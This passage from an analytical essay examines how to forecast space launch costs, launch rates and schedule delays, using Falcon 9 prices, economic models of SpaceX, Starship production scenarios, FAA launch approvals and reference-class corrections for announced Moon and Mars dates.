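Wright's law would have been a useful check on NASA's cost forecast in 1972. GAO lists existing rockets at $900 to $5,600 per pound. At the 21.2% learning rate that Terzi and Nicoli later found, going from $900 to the $160 NASA predicted takes more than seven doublings of cumulative payload, to about 150 times the total launched by then. NASA's plan would have added only about 2,100 tonnes in 12 years. The curve would have shown that NASA was predicting a sharp break from the trend. But the curve would have been too optimistic as well, since the average cost of launch barely fell before the 1990s.

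A few years of Shuttle operations were more informative than the plans. Pielke and Byerly used eight years of flight rates and costs to project the program's next twenty years, and *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program* reports that this was enough for rough estimates.

### Falcon 9's list price

Falcon 9 has the launch rate that the Shuttle never reached, so it is a better test of whether experience makes launch cheaper. Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, applied Wright's law to Falcon 9's flights. At NASA's default learning rate of 15%, the real cost of a launch should have fallen by about 70% between 2012 and 2026. A fall that large requires cumulative flights to double about 7.4 times, to roughly 170 times the starting number, which was possible because Falcon 9 had flown only a handful of times by 2012.

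Over the same period, the advertised price fell by less than 6% after inflation. Rao collected SpaceX's published prices for a single launch, without adjusting them for inflation:

| Year | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | $54 million |
| 2014–2016 | $61.2 million |
| 2019–2021 | $62 million |
| 2022–2023 | $67 million |
| 2024 | $69.75 million |
| 2025 | $69.85 million |
| 2026 | $74 million |

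If cost had fallen by 70% and SpaceX had kept the same percentage markup, the price today would be about $16 million in 2012 dollars. Comparing prices per launch slightly understates the fall in price, because Falcon 9 now carries considerably more than it did in 2012, so the price per kilogram has fallen further. The 70% figure is also calculated from an assumed learning rate, and nobody outside SpaceX has observed the actual change in cost.

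### How savings can stay inside the company

Rao explains the flat price with a model of two launch companies and two satellite networks. One launch company, representing SpaceX, owns one of the networks. The other network and outside customers, such as governments, have to buy launches. SpaceX has lower costs than its rival but can make only a limited number of launches, while the rival has no launch limit.

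SpaceX must divide its launches between its own satellites and paying customers. It does best when one more launch is worth the same in either use:

R′(N) − c = p − m/(2b).

On the left, R′(N) is the extra revenue SpaceX gets from one more of its own satellites when it has N of them, and c is the cost of building and operating that satellite. On the right, p is the market price of a launch, m is the number of launches SpaceX sells, and b is how strongly outside demand responds to price. The m/(2b) term appears because selling one more launch lowers the price SpaceX gets for all the launches it sells.

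SpaceX's launch cost doesn't appear in this condition because SpaceX pays it on every launch, whoever owns the payload. Cheaper launches therefore don't change how SpaceX divides its launches between its own payloads and its customers'. The rival then sets the price for the customers SpaceX doesn't serve, based on its own costs and the remaining demand, so SpaceX's savings don't affect the market price.

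In Rao's illustrative example, SpaceX has 12 launches at a cost of 1 each, and its rival's launches cost 2 each. Solving the equations shows that SpaceX uses 10.6 launches for its own satellites and sells 1.4 at a price of 6.1. If the satellite network were a separate company, the price would be 4.4. If SpaceX's launch cost halves, the price stays at 6.1 and SpaceX keeps the whole saving of 6.

This depends on launches being scarce. Rao argues that they will remain so because capacity costs money, so a company will stop building it while an extra launch is still worth more than it costs to fly. Additional capacity still lowers the price. In the example, doubling SpaceX's launches to 24 reduces it from 6.1 to 5.1, and SpaceX's own satellites take 83% of the additional launches. If AI made it possible to build rockets much faster, the tonnage launched could therefore grow a lot before the price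 fell much for outside customers.

The model fits the years since Starlink began better than the years before. SpaceX started launching Starlink satellites in bulk in 2019, and by then the advertised price had risen to $62 million. A simpler explanation for the earlier period is that SpaceX was already cheaper than its competitors and had little reason to cut prices further.

Government contracts also suggest that competition lowers launch prices. Su and colleagues recount that SpaceX won its first contract for an Air Force satellite by bidding 40% below United Launch Alliance (ULA), the joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that had been the only supplier. ULA then cut its prices by as much as a third. In 2023 it won contracts for its new Vulcan rocket at about $3,293 per kilogram, compared with $3,317 for Falcon 9. ULA reached that price because it had to match SpaceX, and it can't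 have done so through experience with Vulcan, which had not yet flown.

### What a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX

SpaceX doesn't publish the cost of a launch, but Su and colleagues' model of the American launch industry gives a rough estimate. They assume that companies bid to maximize long-run profit and that the government weighs price against experience. They then find the costs and preferences that best fit the prices and choices in 267 government launches from 2002 to 2023. However, several important inputs are assumptions.

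| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability gained by doubling recent launches | 1.3 percentage points | Estimated from 1,934 government launches worldwide |
| Extra the US government would pay for doubled know-how | $25 million per launch | Estimated from US prices and choices |
| Starting costs of each type of rocket, before learning | Different for old and new rockets | Estimated from US prices and choices |
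| Fall in cost when know-how doubles | 15% | Assumed, from NASA figures for aerospace |
| Know-how lost in a year without a launch | Half | Assumed |
| Cost of developing a new rocket | $16.5 billion on average | Assumed, from reported and projected costs |

For Falcon 9 at the model's highest level of know-how, their cost formula gives

exp(0.373 − 0.234 × ln 15) ≈ 0.77,

or about $770 per kilogram of capacity in 2010 dollars. That is $12 million for the 15-tonne rocket in the model. The average price the government paid SpaceX was about $3,600 per kilogram.

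Su and colleagues also ran the model without cost learning, and it matched the data about as well. They prefer the 15% version because the industry believes that costs fall with experience. We therefore can't tell from American launch prices whether experience reduced cost, and Rao's 70% remains unconfirmed. Without learning, the implied cost of Falcon 9 is about $1,250 per kilogram, so in both versions SpaceX charged roughly three to five times its cost. This supports Rao's view that price has diverged from cost, though it depends on the assumption about how SpaceX bids.

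The value of experience is better supported than its effect on cost. The government would pay $25 million for doubled know-how, far more than the $6.6 million that the gain in reliability is worth for a navigation satellite. Some military payloads cost more than such satellites, and the government may value experience for other reasons, such as fewer delays. The forgetting rate deserves more caution, because Su and colleagues chose it to approximate a two-year count of launches and did not measure it. If the Shuttle's know-how had faded at that rate, by half each year, each of the long groundings would have erased more than 80% of it.

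### Checking Suncatcher's curve

Google's Suncatcher curve ends with Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and about 400 tonnes launched. SpaceX has launched much more since, so we can extend the curve at its 20% learning rate and compare the price it predicts with the real one.

The exact mass isn't needed. BryceTech counts 2,225 tonnes for SpaceX in 2025, and an 82% share of the world's payload would add about 1,700 tonnes by late September 2026. Adding only these to the original 400 gives about 4,400 tonnes, which leaves out several years of launches. Filling in 2020 to 2024 by projecting the industry's 31% growth backward gives about 9,700. The curve's predictions are

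- $1,800 × 0.8^3.45 ≈ $830 per kilogram at 4,400 tonnes
- $1,800 × 0.8^4.60 ≈ $650 per kilogram at 9,700 tonnes.

Falcon 9's list price is about $3,200 per kilogram at full capacity, four to five times what the curve predicts. Falcon 9 has always been more expensive per kilogram than Falcon Heavy, but even if Falcon Heavy's price had stayed at $1,800, it would be more than twice the prediction. The curve has so far failed as a forecast of prices.

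The curve does better as a forecast of cost. Su and colleagues' model implies two figures, about $1,100 and $1,800 per kilogram in 2024 dollars, which are between 1.3 and 2.8 times the prediction. Starship could also bring the price back toward the curve in one step, since SpaceX put no new rocket in orbit between Falcon Heavy and it. But even the $1,000 per kilogram that Terzi and Nicoli expect at first would be above the prediction.

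If the same 20% curve starts from the implied costs and the mass launched so far, SpaceX would reach $200 per kilogram after launching between 0.9 million and 9 million tonnes, rather than 370,000.

### A checklist for launch-cost forecasts

- Find out whether the figure is a cost or a price. If outside customers are supposed to pay it, start from current prices and look for a competitor that could force them down.
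- Check what the forecaster divided by what. Recalculate the figure with the expected load instead of the maximum, and with development cost spread over the planned flights.
- Find the assumed launch rate and recalculate the cost at a quarter of it. If the forecast is still attractive, it can survive a shortfall as large as the Shuttle's.
- Ask which payloads would fill those flights and who has agreed to pay for them. Set aside any that exist only if launch becomes as cheap as forecast.
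- Look for refurbishment times and staffing from vehicles that have flown. For Starship's upper stage, wait for several reflights of the same vehicle before relying on a low figure.
- Count the doublings between today's cost and the forecast, then work out how many tonnes they require. If the planned traffic falls far short, the forecast depends on a new design, and the evidence for that design matters more than the curve.
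- Stop the data five or ten years ago, refit the curve and compare its prediction with what happened. Use the size of the miss as a minimum for the error range.
- Include at least one long grounding in the schedule, with the workforce still on the payroll.

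## Turning production rates into tonnes in orbit

The Shuttle's projected cost per flight assumed a launch rate that NASA never came near, so forecasters need an independent estimate of launch rates. Companies mostly publish how many rockets or satellites they build, or hope to build. Converting these figures into tonnes in orbit takes several steps, and forecasters can be too optimistic at each one.

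### What the factories turn out

Falcon 9's upper stage is the simplest case because SpaceX discards one on every flight. Its 165 launches in 2025 therefore used 165 new upper stages, about one every two days. Each has a single Merlin engine, so SpaceX also needed 165 Merlins for the upper stages, plus nine for every new booster.

Starship's output is harder to estimate. In *I got to tour SpaceX's Starfactory facility in Starbase, Texas*, Dinner (2026) described the inventory as "anything but lacking", which suggests that SpaceX builds the vehicles faster than it flies them. The flights therefore give a minimum. SpaceX launched four Starships in 2026 up to mid-November, each with 39 Raptor engines, so it used 156 Raptors if none had flown before. The production line for these engines is new. *How SpaceX Streamlined the Raptor Engine* (Potter, 2026) dates the first flight of the current version,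 Raptor 3, to May 2026.

Satellite makers disclose more. SpaceX's factory in Redmond, Washington, made about 70 Starlink satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026, a rate of about 3,640 a year, according to GeekWire's report on the company's stock-market filing. SpaceX launched only about 2,500 in 2025, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the transition to advanced AI. The periods differ, but SpaceX seems to be making satellites faster than it launches them. The gap is wider at Amazon. An Amazon executive said in May 2026 that the company could make "tens of satellites a week", up from one a month just over a year earlier, but it had only a little more than 300 in orbit.

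China's constellations are smaller than Starlink. One of them, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has run an AI model in orbit and had 12 working satellites when Forethought wrote. Jonathan McDowell's November count put all active satellites outside Starlink, including every Chinese one, at about 6,100.

SpaceX's targets for Starship are far above anything it has reached. Forethought mentions an eventual goal of about 365 new vehicles a year. In August 2026, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, predicted that Starship would fly at least once a day within about a year (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). SpaceX has flown Starship at most five times in any year, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026).

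### From vehicles to tonnes

The tonnage follows from four numbers:

tonnes per year = vehicles in service × flights per vehicle per year × payload per flight × success rate.

For a stage that flies only once, like Falcon 9's upper stage, the tonnage reaching orbit depends on how many stages the factory builds. Launch failures barely reduce Falcon's total, since Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX as putting its success rate above 99%.

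The booster, by contrast, is reused. Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) reports that one booster has flown 36 times in about five years, or about seven times a year. At that pace, two dozen boosters could have flown every Falcon launch in 2025.

Once both stages fly again, flights per vehicle has the most room to grow. Doubling the output of a factory takes buildings, machines and staff, while going from one flight a year to fifty multiplies the tonnage by fifty with the same fleet. But vehicles also crash and wear out. If SpaceX builds P vehicles a year, and each makes L flights on average before SpaceX loses or retires it, then in the long run

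launches per year = P × L.

Turnaround time does not affect the long-run launch rate. Vehicles that fly more often wear out sooner, so a faster turnaround means a smaller fleet but the same number of launches. Turnaround time matters a great deal in the first years, while few vehicles have worn out. After that, the number of flights each vehicle can make matters more.

The success rate matters mainly through its effect on L, the average vehicle life. Reducing the success rate from 99% to 96% directly lowers the payload delivered by only about 3%. But if each failure also destroys the vehicle, L can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of failure, so its upper limit falls from 100 flights to 25.

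### Forethought's two fleets

Forethought uses this kind of arithmetic to estimate how fast SpaceX could launch orbital data centers, assuming no transformative AI. In its slow scenario, Starship reaches rapid reuse in mid-2030. By 2031 three factories have built 18 Starships, and each needs six days between flights:

18 × 365 / 6 = 1,095 launches in 2031.

These carry about 4 gigawatts of computing, or 3.65 megawatts per launch.

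In the fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives in 2027, and four factories have built at least 48 Starships by early 2028. The growing fleet makes more than 10,000 launches that year. At 3.65 megawatts per launch, three years of 10,000 launches each would supply about 110 gigawatts, which is roughly consistent with the scenario's total of up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

Both scenarios need fairly modest factories. Three factories that each finish a ship every two months would build eighteen ships in a year, and the fast case needs four factories that each finish one a month. Nearly all the launches come from flying each ship very often.

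| Case | Ships | Flights per ship per year | Tonnes per flight | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 upper stages, 2025 | 165 | 1 | 13.5 | 2,225 |
| Slow scenario, 2031 | 18 | 61 | 150 | 164,000 |
| Fast scenario, 2028 | 48 | 208 | 150 | 1.5 million |
| Slow fleet at B1067's pace, current Starship payload | 18 | 7 | 100 | 12,600 |

The last row is a sensitivity test, not a forecast. Changing two assumptions cuts the slow scenario's tonnage by more than 90%, but the remainder is still about four times what the world launched in 2025.

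The scenarios are also hard to reconcile with Forethought's cost estimates. Its middle estimate of launch cost, about $100 per kilogram, assumes that each ship flies about ten times. At that rate, the slow case's 18 ships could make only about 180 flights in total, and its 1,095 launches would require about 110 ships. The $50 estimate assumes 25 flights per ship, which would require 44 ships in the slow case and 400 in the fast case. Even the most optimistic row of the cost table assumes only 100 flights per ship, about half of what each of the fast case's 48 ships would have to fly in 2028 alone.

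Accidents would add to this. If SpaceX lost a ship on 1% of flights, the slow fleet would lose 11 of its 18 ships in a year, which three factories could just about replace. The fast fleet would lose 100, twice as many as its factories build.

The conversion from tonnes to gigawatts is uncertain too. Four gigawatts from 164,000 tonnes is about 24 kilowatts per tonne, while SpaceX's plan for 100 gigawatts a year assumes 100 kilowatts per tonne. If SpaceX is right, the slow scenario's launches would carry about 16 gigawatts. But Forethought calculates that solar arrays like those on Starlink's V3 satellites alone would weigh more than SpaceX's plan allows for the whole satellite, so the plan depends on much lighter arrays.

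### What Starship had done by December 2026

The fast scenario has Starship deploying V3 satellites in 2026, and Starship did so. Its first orbital flight, on 28 September, released 26 of them (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, 2026), and the November flight released another 26 (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026).

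Rapid reuse in 2027 is a much bigger step. By early December SpaceX had not reflown the upper stage it caught in November, so nobody can measure the ship's turnaround yet. The September and November launches were 46 days apart and used different vehicles, because SpaceX didn't try to recover either stage in September. In July, Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) covered a launch eight days after an abort and the engine work that followed. Those eight days are longer than the whole turnaround in the slow scenario, although the rocket had not lifted off in the aborted attempt.

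Practice should shorten these times. Falcon 9's record turnaround is nine days, according to Forethought, but the record is a poor guide to the average. A booster that always took nine days would fly 40 times a year, while B1067 has averaged seven flights a year. This is partly because SpaceX had other boosters to use and needed a new upper stage for every launch, so seven isn't a technical limit.

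Forethought's turnaround time starts when the tower catches the ship, so time in flight must also be counted. The November ship flew for 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). Adding that to a one-day turnaround allows about 190 flights a year instead of 365. The fast scenario still roughly holds, since 48 ships would make about 9,000 launches a year and the fleet is still growing. The slow scenario falls to about 950 launches a year.

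Payload per launch is easier to correct. Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026) reports that SpaceX hopes to carry up to 60 V3 satellites at a time. If 60 would fill the current Starship's planned 100 tonnes, the 26 satellites on each of its two orbital flights weighed about 43 tonnes, for a total of roughly 87 tonnes. SpaceX chose light loads for these test flights, so an estimate for 2031 shouldn't use 43 tonnes per launch, but it also shouldn't use 150 without evidence from a later version of the rocket.

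Someone also has to build the payload. A V3 satellite's solar array produces about 50 kilowatts, so 4 gigawatts would take 80,000 of them, or 22 years of production at Redmond's early-2026 rate. Data center satellites will probably be larger. Even so, Forethought expects that chip production may become the limit before launch does.

### How fast other industries have grown

Going from four launches in 2026 to 1,095 in 2031 means tripling every year for five years, while reaching 10,000 in 2028 means growing fifty-fold two years in a row. A test program flies rarely by design, so a jump at the start wouldn't be surprising, but two consecutive years of fifty-fold growth would be.

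The closest precedent is Falcon 9. Forethought describes its production as rising from about 25 rockets in 2020 to 165 in 2025, but these figures count launches, most of which used boosters that had already flown. Launches grew 46% a year, and at that rate Starship would make its 1,095 launches in about 2041. The comparison is supported by the fact that both rockets have the same company, the same regulator and similar pads. It is probably too pessimistic, though, because each Falcon launch needed a new upper stage.

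American aircraft production in the Second World War grew faster. Factories built roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year. This suggests that industry can keep doubling its output of complicated machines for several years when a government buys everything and there are car plants to convert. At that pace Starship would reach 1,095 launches in about 2034. However, the wartime record is evidence about how fast factories can build machines, and both scenarios rely much more on reusing rockets.

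Boeing, in a mature industry, builds about 38 to 42 of its 737 airliners a month. That is roughly 460 to 500 a year, more than the 365 Starships a year that SpaceX talks about. But Boeing took decades to develop its tooling and suppliers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also licenses rocket launches, has capped its production rate because of quality problems. The comparison makes SpaceX's target believable eventually, but gives no reason to expect it soon. Forethought also mentions that airliners make three to seven flights a day, as a rough limit on turnaround. This is weak evidence for Starship, because airliners don't have to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C.

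Car manufacturing is mostly useful as evidence of how quickly factories can be built. Tesla opened five large factories between 2016 and 2022 and finished the one in Shanghai in 168 working days. SpaceX could presumably build factory halls as quickly. Tesla's output of more than 10,000 cars a month from one factory floor has little bearing on rocket production, because rockets are far larger and SpaceX still redesigns them between flights.

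Amazon's satellite factory may be the best evidence for a steep start. Its production rate rose more than eightyfold in little over a year, from one satellite a month to at least twenty a week. The factory also shows how far a production rate can be ahead of what is in orbit.

### Pads, propellant and airspace

With full reuse, each Starship flight needs the tower to launch the rocket, catch the booster and later catch the ship. At one launch a day from each pad, the slow scenario needs three pads and the fast one 27. Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, has two. An accident can also take a pad out of use for months, as happened to Blue Origin in May.

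Each launch burns about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, enough to fill 225 tanker trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. At 1,095 launches a year, the pads would need 13,500 tonnes a day. Whatever the world supply, SpaceX would have to make oxygen next to the pads and bring in methane by pipeline. Ordinary heavy industry can do both, but a pipeline needs land and permits, which would still take time to get even if AI designed the pipeline in an afternoon.

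Airspace is harder to expand. Airlines must fly around launch areas and places where debris might fall, according to IT之家. Ten thousand launches a year would mean 27 launches and up to 55 landings a day. Airlines can reroute for an occasional test, but at that rate some airspace near the launch sites would be closed for much of the day.

### How many launches the US allows

Forethought counts 145 approved Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of orbital computing. According to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), 25 of these are for Starbase, which leaves 120 for sites in Florida.

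The total may rise, because SpaceX has asked for up to 100 launches a year at Starbase, then up to 456 "within several years". The 456 launches would fly only on weekdays, at a rate of nearly two a day. The FAA opened its environmental review in October 2026, and anything above 456 would need another one. The agency has not yet published a draft, and it has extended the first round of public comments to 7 December (Jspace News, *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan*, 2026).

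If the FAA grants the full request and the Florida approvals stay as they are, SpaceX could launch 576 Starships a year. That is about half the number needed in the slow scenario and 6% of the number needed in the fast one. Musk's forecast of a flight a day by August 2027 would require two and a half times as many launches as are now allowed.

In July the government proposed easing environmental reviews for launches by letting the FAA waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act (Pawlyk 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objects that these reviews are how people find out what launches do to their surroundings. Johnson adds that the FAA's projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year, so the agency would be giving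 up the reviews without knowing how much traffic to expect. SpaceX plans to spend up to $100 billion on another large launch site in Louisiana, which would need its own approvals.

The limit has no effect yet, because SpaceX has used only four of its 25 permitted launches at Starbase this year. It would start to matter once SpaceX reflies ships routinely. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists launch cadence and FAA licenses among its main risks. An estimate for the early 2030s should calculate how much the fleet could fly and how much the government would allow, then use the smaller number. At 100 tonnes per flight, present approvals allow 14,500 tonnes a year. The full Starbase request would raise this to 57,600 tonnes, about 18 times what the world launched in 2025.

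## Correcting announced schedules for delay

Musk forecast daily Starship flights by August 2027, and he made a bolder forecast the same year. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, quotes a post in which he puts Starship "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights". That would be 8,760 launches a year, about 15 times what the government would allow even if it granted SpaceX's whole Starbase request. It's better to measure how late similar promises have been and correct such dates for that than to copy them into an estimate, which is naive. Ignoring them would waste information, since the people who announce them also build the rockets.

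### Promises that came true late

| Milestone | Promise made | Promised for | Happened | Years late | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Launch System, first flight | Oct 2010 | 2016 | Nov 2022 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Falcon Heavy, first flight | Apr 2011 | 2013 | Feb 2018 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Crew Dragon, first astronauts | Sep 2014 | 2017 | May 2020 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Starlink, first public service | Jan 2015 | about Jan 2020 | Oct 2020 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
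| Orion, first crewed flight | Sep 2015 | Apr 2023 | Apr 2026 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Starship, first orbit | Sep 2019 | Mar 2020 | Sep 2026 | 6.5 | 14 |

The Space Launch System (SLS) is the rocket NASA built for Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon, and Orion is the crew capsule. The other four are SpaceX projects. A milestone promised for a given year counts as on time through 31 December of that year. The multiple is the time the milestone took divided by the time promised, both measured from the announcement.

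Starship's multiple is very large because the predicted time was so short, although in years Starship was only slightly later than SLS. On 28 September 2019 Musk hoped to reach orbit in less than six months, and AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) confirms that the rocket got there exactly seven years later. SpaceX had already flown Starship to nearly orbital speed in March 2024 and chose not to go further. Counting that flight as the milestone would make Starship four years late, with a multiple of about 9.

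The median multiple is 1.8 and the median delay is about 3.5 years. These figures come from only six well-known projects, and people tend to remember the projects with long delays. *NASA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's yearly review of the agency's major projects, covers more projects and finds shorter delays. It puts the combined delay of 18 projects at 14 years, or about nine months each. One space probe, IMAP, launched three months early.

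Nine months is too small a correction for most announcements. Most of the 18 projects aren't finished, so they may still slip. NASA also sets the dates in this comparison only after completing a preliminary design, and it adds spare time to them. A chief executive announcing a date at a conference usually has neither a preliminary design nor spare time in the schedule. Annual figures understate delays even more. GAO lists a delay of one month in the past year for NASA's quiet supersonic airplane, which flew more than three and a half years after its original date.

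### Dates that keep moving

A forecaster should record every revision of a date as well as the first promise. NASA has revised its date for the first Artemis landing four times:

| Set in | Target for the landing |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | mid-2027 |
| mid-2025 | early 2028 |

NASA wrote in 2020 that it had accepted a challenge to land by 2024, more than four years earlier than it had planned. The landing is now scheduled for about the date planned before that change.

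Revisions give another way to correct a date. If a target recedes by s years for every year that passes, and R years remain on the official schedule, the real wait is

R / (1 − s).

Between March 2019 and December 2026, the landing target slipped 3.2 years in 7.7 years, so s is about 0.42. The current target, early 2028, is 1.25 years away. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the wait will be about 2.2 years, which puts the landing in early 2029.

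The same formula gives no date for Mars. In April 2016 SpaceX planned to land an uncrewed capsule there in 2018, but it dropped the plan the next year. Musk also spoke in 2016 of launching people in 2024. In September 2017 he presented a schedule with two cargo ships landing in 2022 and people leaving in 2024. By September 2024 the plan was for uncrewed ships to leave in 2026 and people in 2028. In February 2026 Musk turned SpaceX toward building a city on the Moon, which might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 on Mars (Коммерсантъ's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026)). In an interview that December, he expected an uncrewed Starship to land on Mars in five to six years (IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026)).

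In 2017 the announced date for the first Starship landing on Mars was about five years away, and in 2026 it was five or six years away. The target has receded by more than a year per year, so s is above 1. Part of this delay comes from a deliberate change of priorities, and it doesn't mean that SpaceX will never land there, but the announced date is of very little use for predicting when. Mars dates also slip in large steps because good departure opportunities come only every 26 months, so a ship that is one month late can arrive two years late.

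Sometimes the milestone changes instead of the date. Artemis III was supposed to land astronauts on the Moon until February 2026, when NASA changed it to a docking test in low Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. NASA now aims to fly the test in summer 2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). After that flight, a table that tracked only mission names would record Artemis III as flown even though the planned landing had not happened.

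### Projects that never finish

Only finished projects have a multiple, so an average of multiples leaves out the worst cases. GAO's figures have a similar gap. Its list of projects with no new delay includes an electric aircraft project that NASA canceled, a lunar space station it paused and a launch tower it stopped building. NASA ordered the tower in 2019 for delivery in February 2023. When it stopped construction three years after that date, it expected delivery no earlier than March 2027, more than twice the promised time.

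The fix is to keep unfinished projects in the list, each at the shortest time it could now take. Adding four of them to the table brings the total to ten and, if current dates hold, raises the median multiple from 1.8 to 2.2. Further slips would raise it more. The canceled Mars capsule and the tower rank above every finished project. On current dates, the Artemis landing has a multiple of 1.6, and the Starship landing on Mars that Musk promised in 2017 has one of at least 2.7.

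### A corrected date for the next Moon landing

Using past projects this way is called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar projects, looks at how long they took, and only then adjusts for how the new one differs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because people who estimate from the details of their own plan tend to overlook how such plans usually turn out.

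Even a crude correction would have improved on NASA's schedule for the Artemis lander, a variant of Starship. In 2023 GAO called the plan to develop it in 79 months ambitious. The average major NASA project takes 13 months longer, according to *GAO*, an article about the audit in the aviation magazine Flying. Using the average would have moved the launch from December 2025 to January 2027, which was still too early, probably because a lander for astronauts is harder to build than the average project.

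A current example is Musk's statement in the December interview that SpaceX has a considerable chance of landing people on the Moon by the end of 2028, which is about 25 months away.

| Correction | Landing |
|---|---|
| None | end of 2028 |
| Multiply by 1.8 (finished projects) | about August 2030 |
| Multiply by 2.2 (with unfinished projects) | mid-2031 |
| Add 3.5 years | mid-2032 |
| NASA's early 2028 target, with its past rate of slipping | early 2029 |

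Adding 3.5 years is probably too much, because most of the promises used to calculate that figure were for dates more than two years away. Multiplying the promised wait by a fixed factor adjusts for its length, but it can fail badly when the wait is very short, as it did with Starship. When the two methods disagree this much, the forecaster should report the range.

In December 2023, a NASA review set February 2028 as the date for the lander, with 70% confidence. According to SpaceNews, NASA was then publicly aiming for September 2026, about a year and a half earlier. The review therefore implied a 30% chance that the lander would be even later than February 2028. The February 2028 date is the better starting point, but it could slip too. NASA also had 70% confidence in a November 2018 date for SLS, and missed it by four years.

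GAO found that by July 2026 NASA was reviewing the February 2028 date and SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for several key events, including a transfer of very cold propellant between two Starships in orbit and an uncrewed landing on the Moon. By mid-November, SpaceX had not yet had two Starships in orbit at once.

Having a second lander improves the odds of a Moon landing by the end of 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that NASA will choose between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers once testing shows which is better. If each had a 25% chance of being ready by the end of 2028, the chance that at least one was ready would be 44%, provided their delays were unrelated. The chance of a landing is lower, since either lander would also need SLS, Orion and working spacesuits. A central estimate of 2030 seems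 fair, with 2028 possible but unlikely.

These multiples apply to doing something once, not to promised rates such as hourly flights, which depend on years of growth after the first flight. The Space Shuttle never reached its promised rate. A forecaster also shouldn't add a delay to a cost curve fitted to past launches, because the data already include the delays of that period.

### Would faster thinking have helped?

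Some of the delay arises because the announced date was too early. A near date helps a company attract investors and staff, and it helps a government claim a success. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* quotes President Trump telling reporters in April 2026 that the Moon program was arguably "ahead of schedule". Engineers can also be sincerely optimistic. Honest AI forecasters could reduce this part of the delay by giving a later, more accurate date, even if the hardware was finished no sooner. If AI systems draw up the schedules, multiplying them by 1.8 may therefore overcorrect.

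Funding is a separate problem. The White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% for 2026 and by 23% for 2027, though Congress largely kept the 2026 budget level. NASA also lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of 36 major projects reported effects, according to GAO. AI could have done some of the departed employees' analysis and paperwork, but it couldn't have approved the budget. A much richer economy might make budgets less tight, however.

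Faster thinking would have saved the most time on redesign. SpaceX switched its Mars rocket from carbon fiber to stainless steel and has since revised it repeatedly. The builders of NASA's launch tower lost time early on to problems with its weight and design. AI engineers might have compared the rocket materials sooner or caught the tower's excess weight before anyone ordered steel for it. They would have helped less with changes prompted only by a failed test.

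Better analysis and planning can save only some of the time that accidents and tests take. SpaceX lost three Starships in flight tests in 2025 and a fourth when a nitrogen tank failed on the ground, and the tank problem came back before the next flight. Better analysis might have prevented the repeat, but a damaged pad still needs rebuilding, and some tests are slow by design. NASA's new electric thrusters need to run for three and a half years to prove that they last. The agency hopes to shorten this by using them on a mission that needs fewer hours of thrust. People or AI could find such shortcuts, but the thrusters would still have to run for the remaining hours.

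Projects can also be delayed by waiting for other projects. A landing needs the rocket, the capsule, the ground equipment, the lander and the suits. If each has an 80% chance of being on time and their delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is only 33%. An earlier GAO audit found that the date of Artemis IV depended largely on the unfinished launch tower. AI would help if it sped up every part, but speeding up only four of the five might not make the landing any earlier. Managers can also remove a dependency, as NASA did in 2026 by giving up the upper stage that needed the new tower. But CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* notes that under the revised plan NASA needs at least one lander in 2027, a year earlier than before.

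NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blames much of the delay on institutions. In a speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he complains of "layers of process, bureaucratic inertia, and endless deliberation" and recalls that Apollo went from its first crewed flight to a Moon landing in nine months. The first two Artemis flights were more than three years apart, and The Space Review reports that Isaacman wants to shorten the interval between flights to about ten months. He was defending a reorganization, however, and Apollo had far more money and accepted more danger. Still, engineers in 1969 had much less computing power than engineers do today, so a shortage of fast analysis can't be the main reason that Artemis is slower.

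### Late, and sometimes bigger than planned

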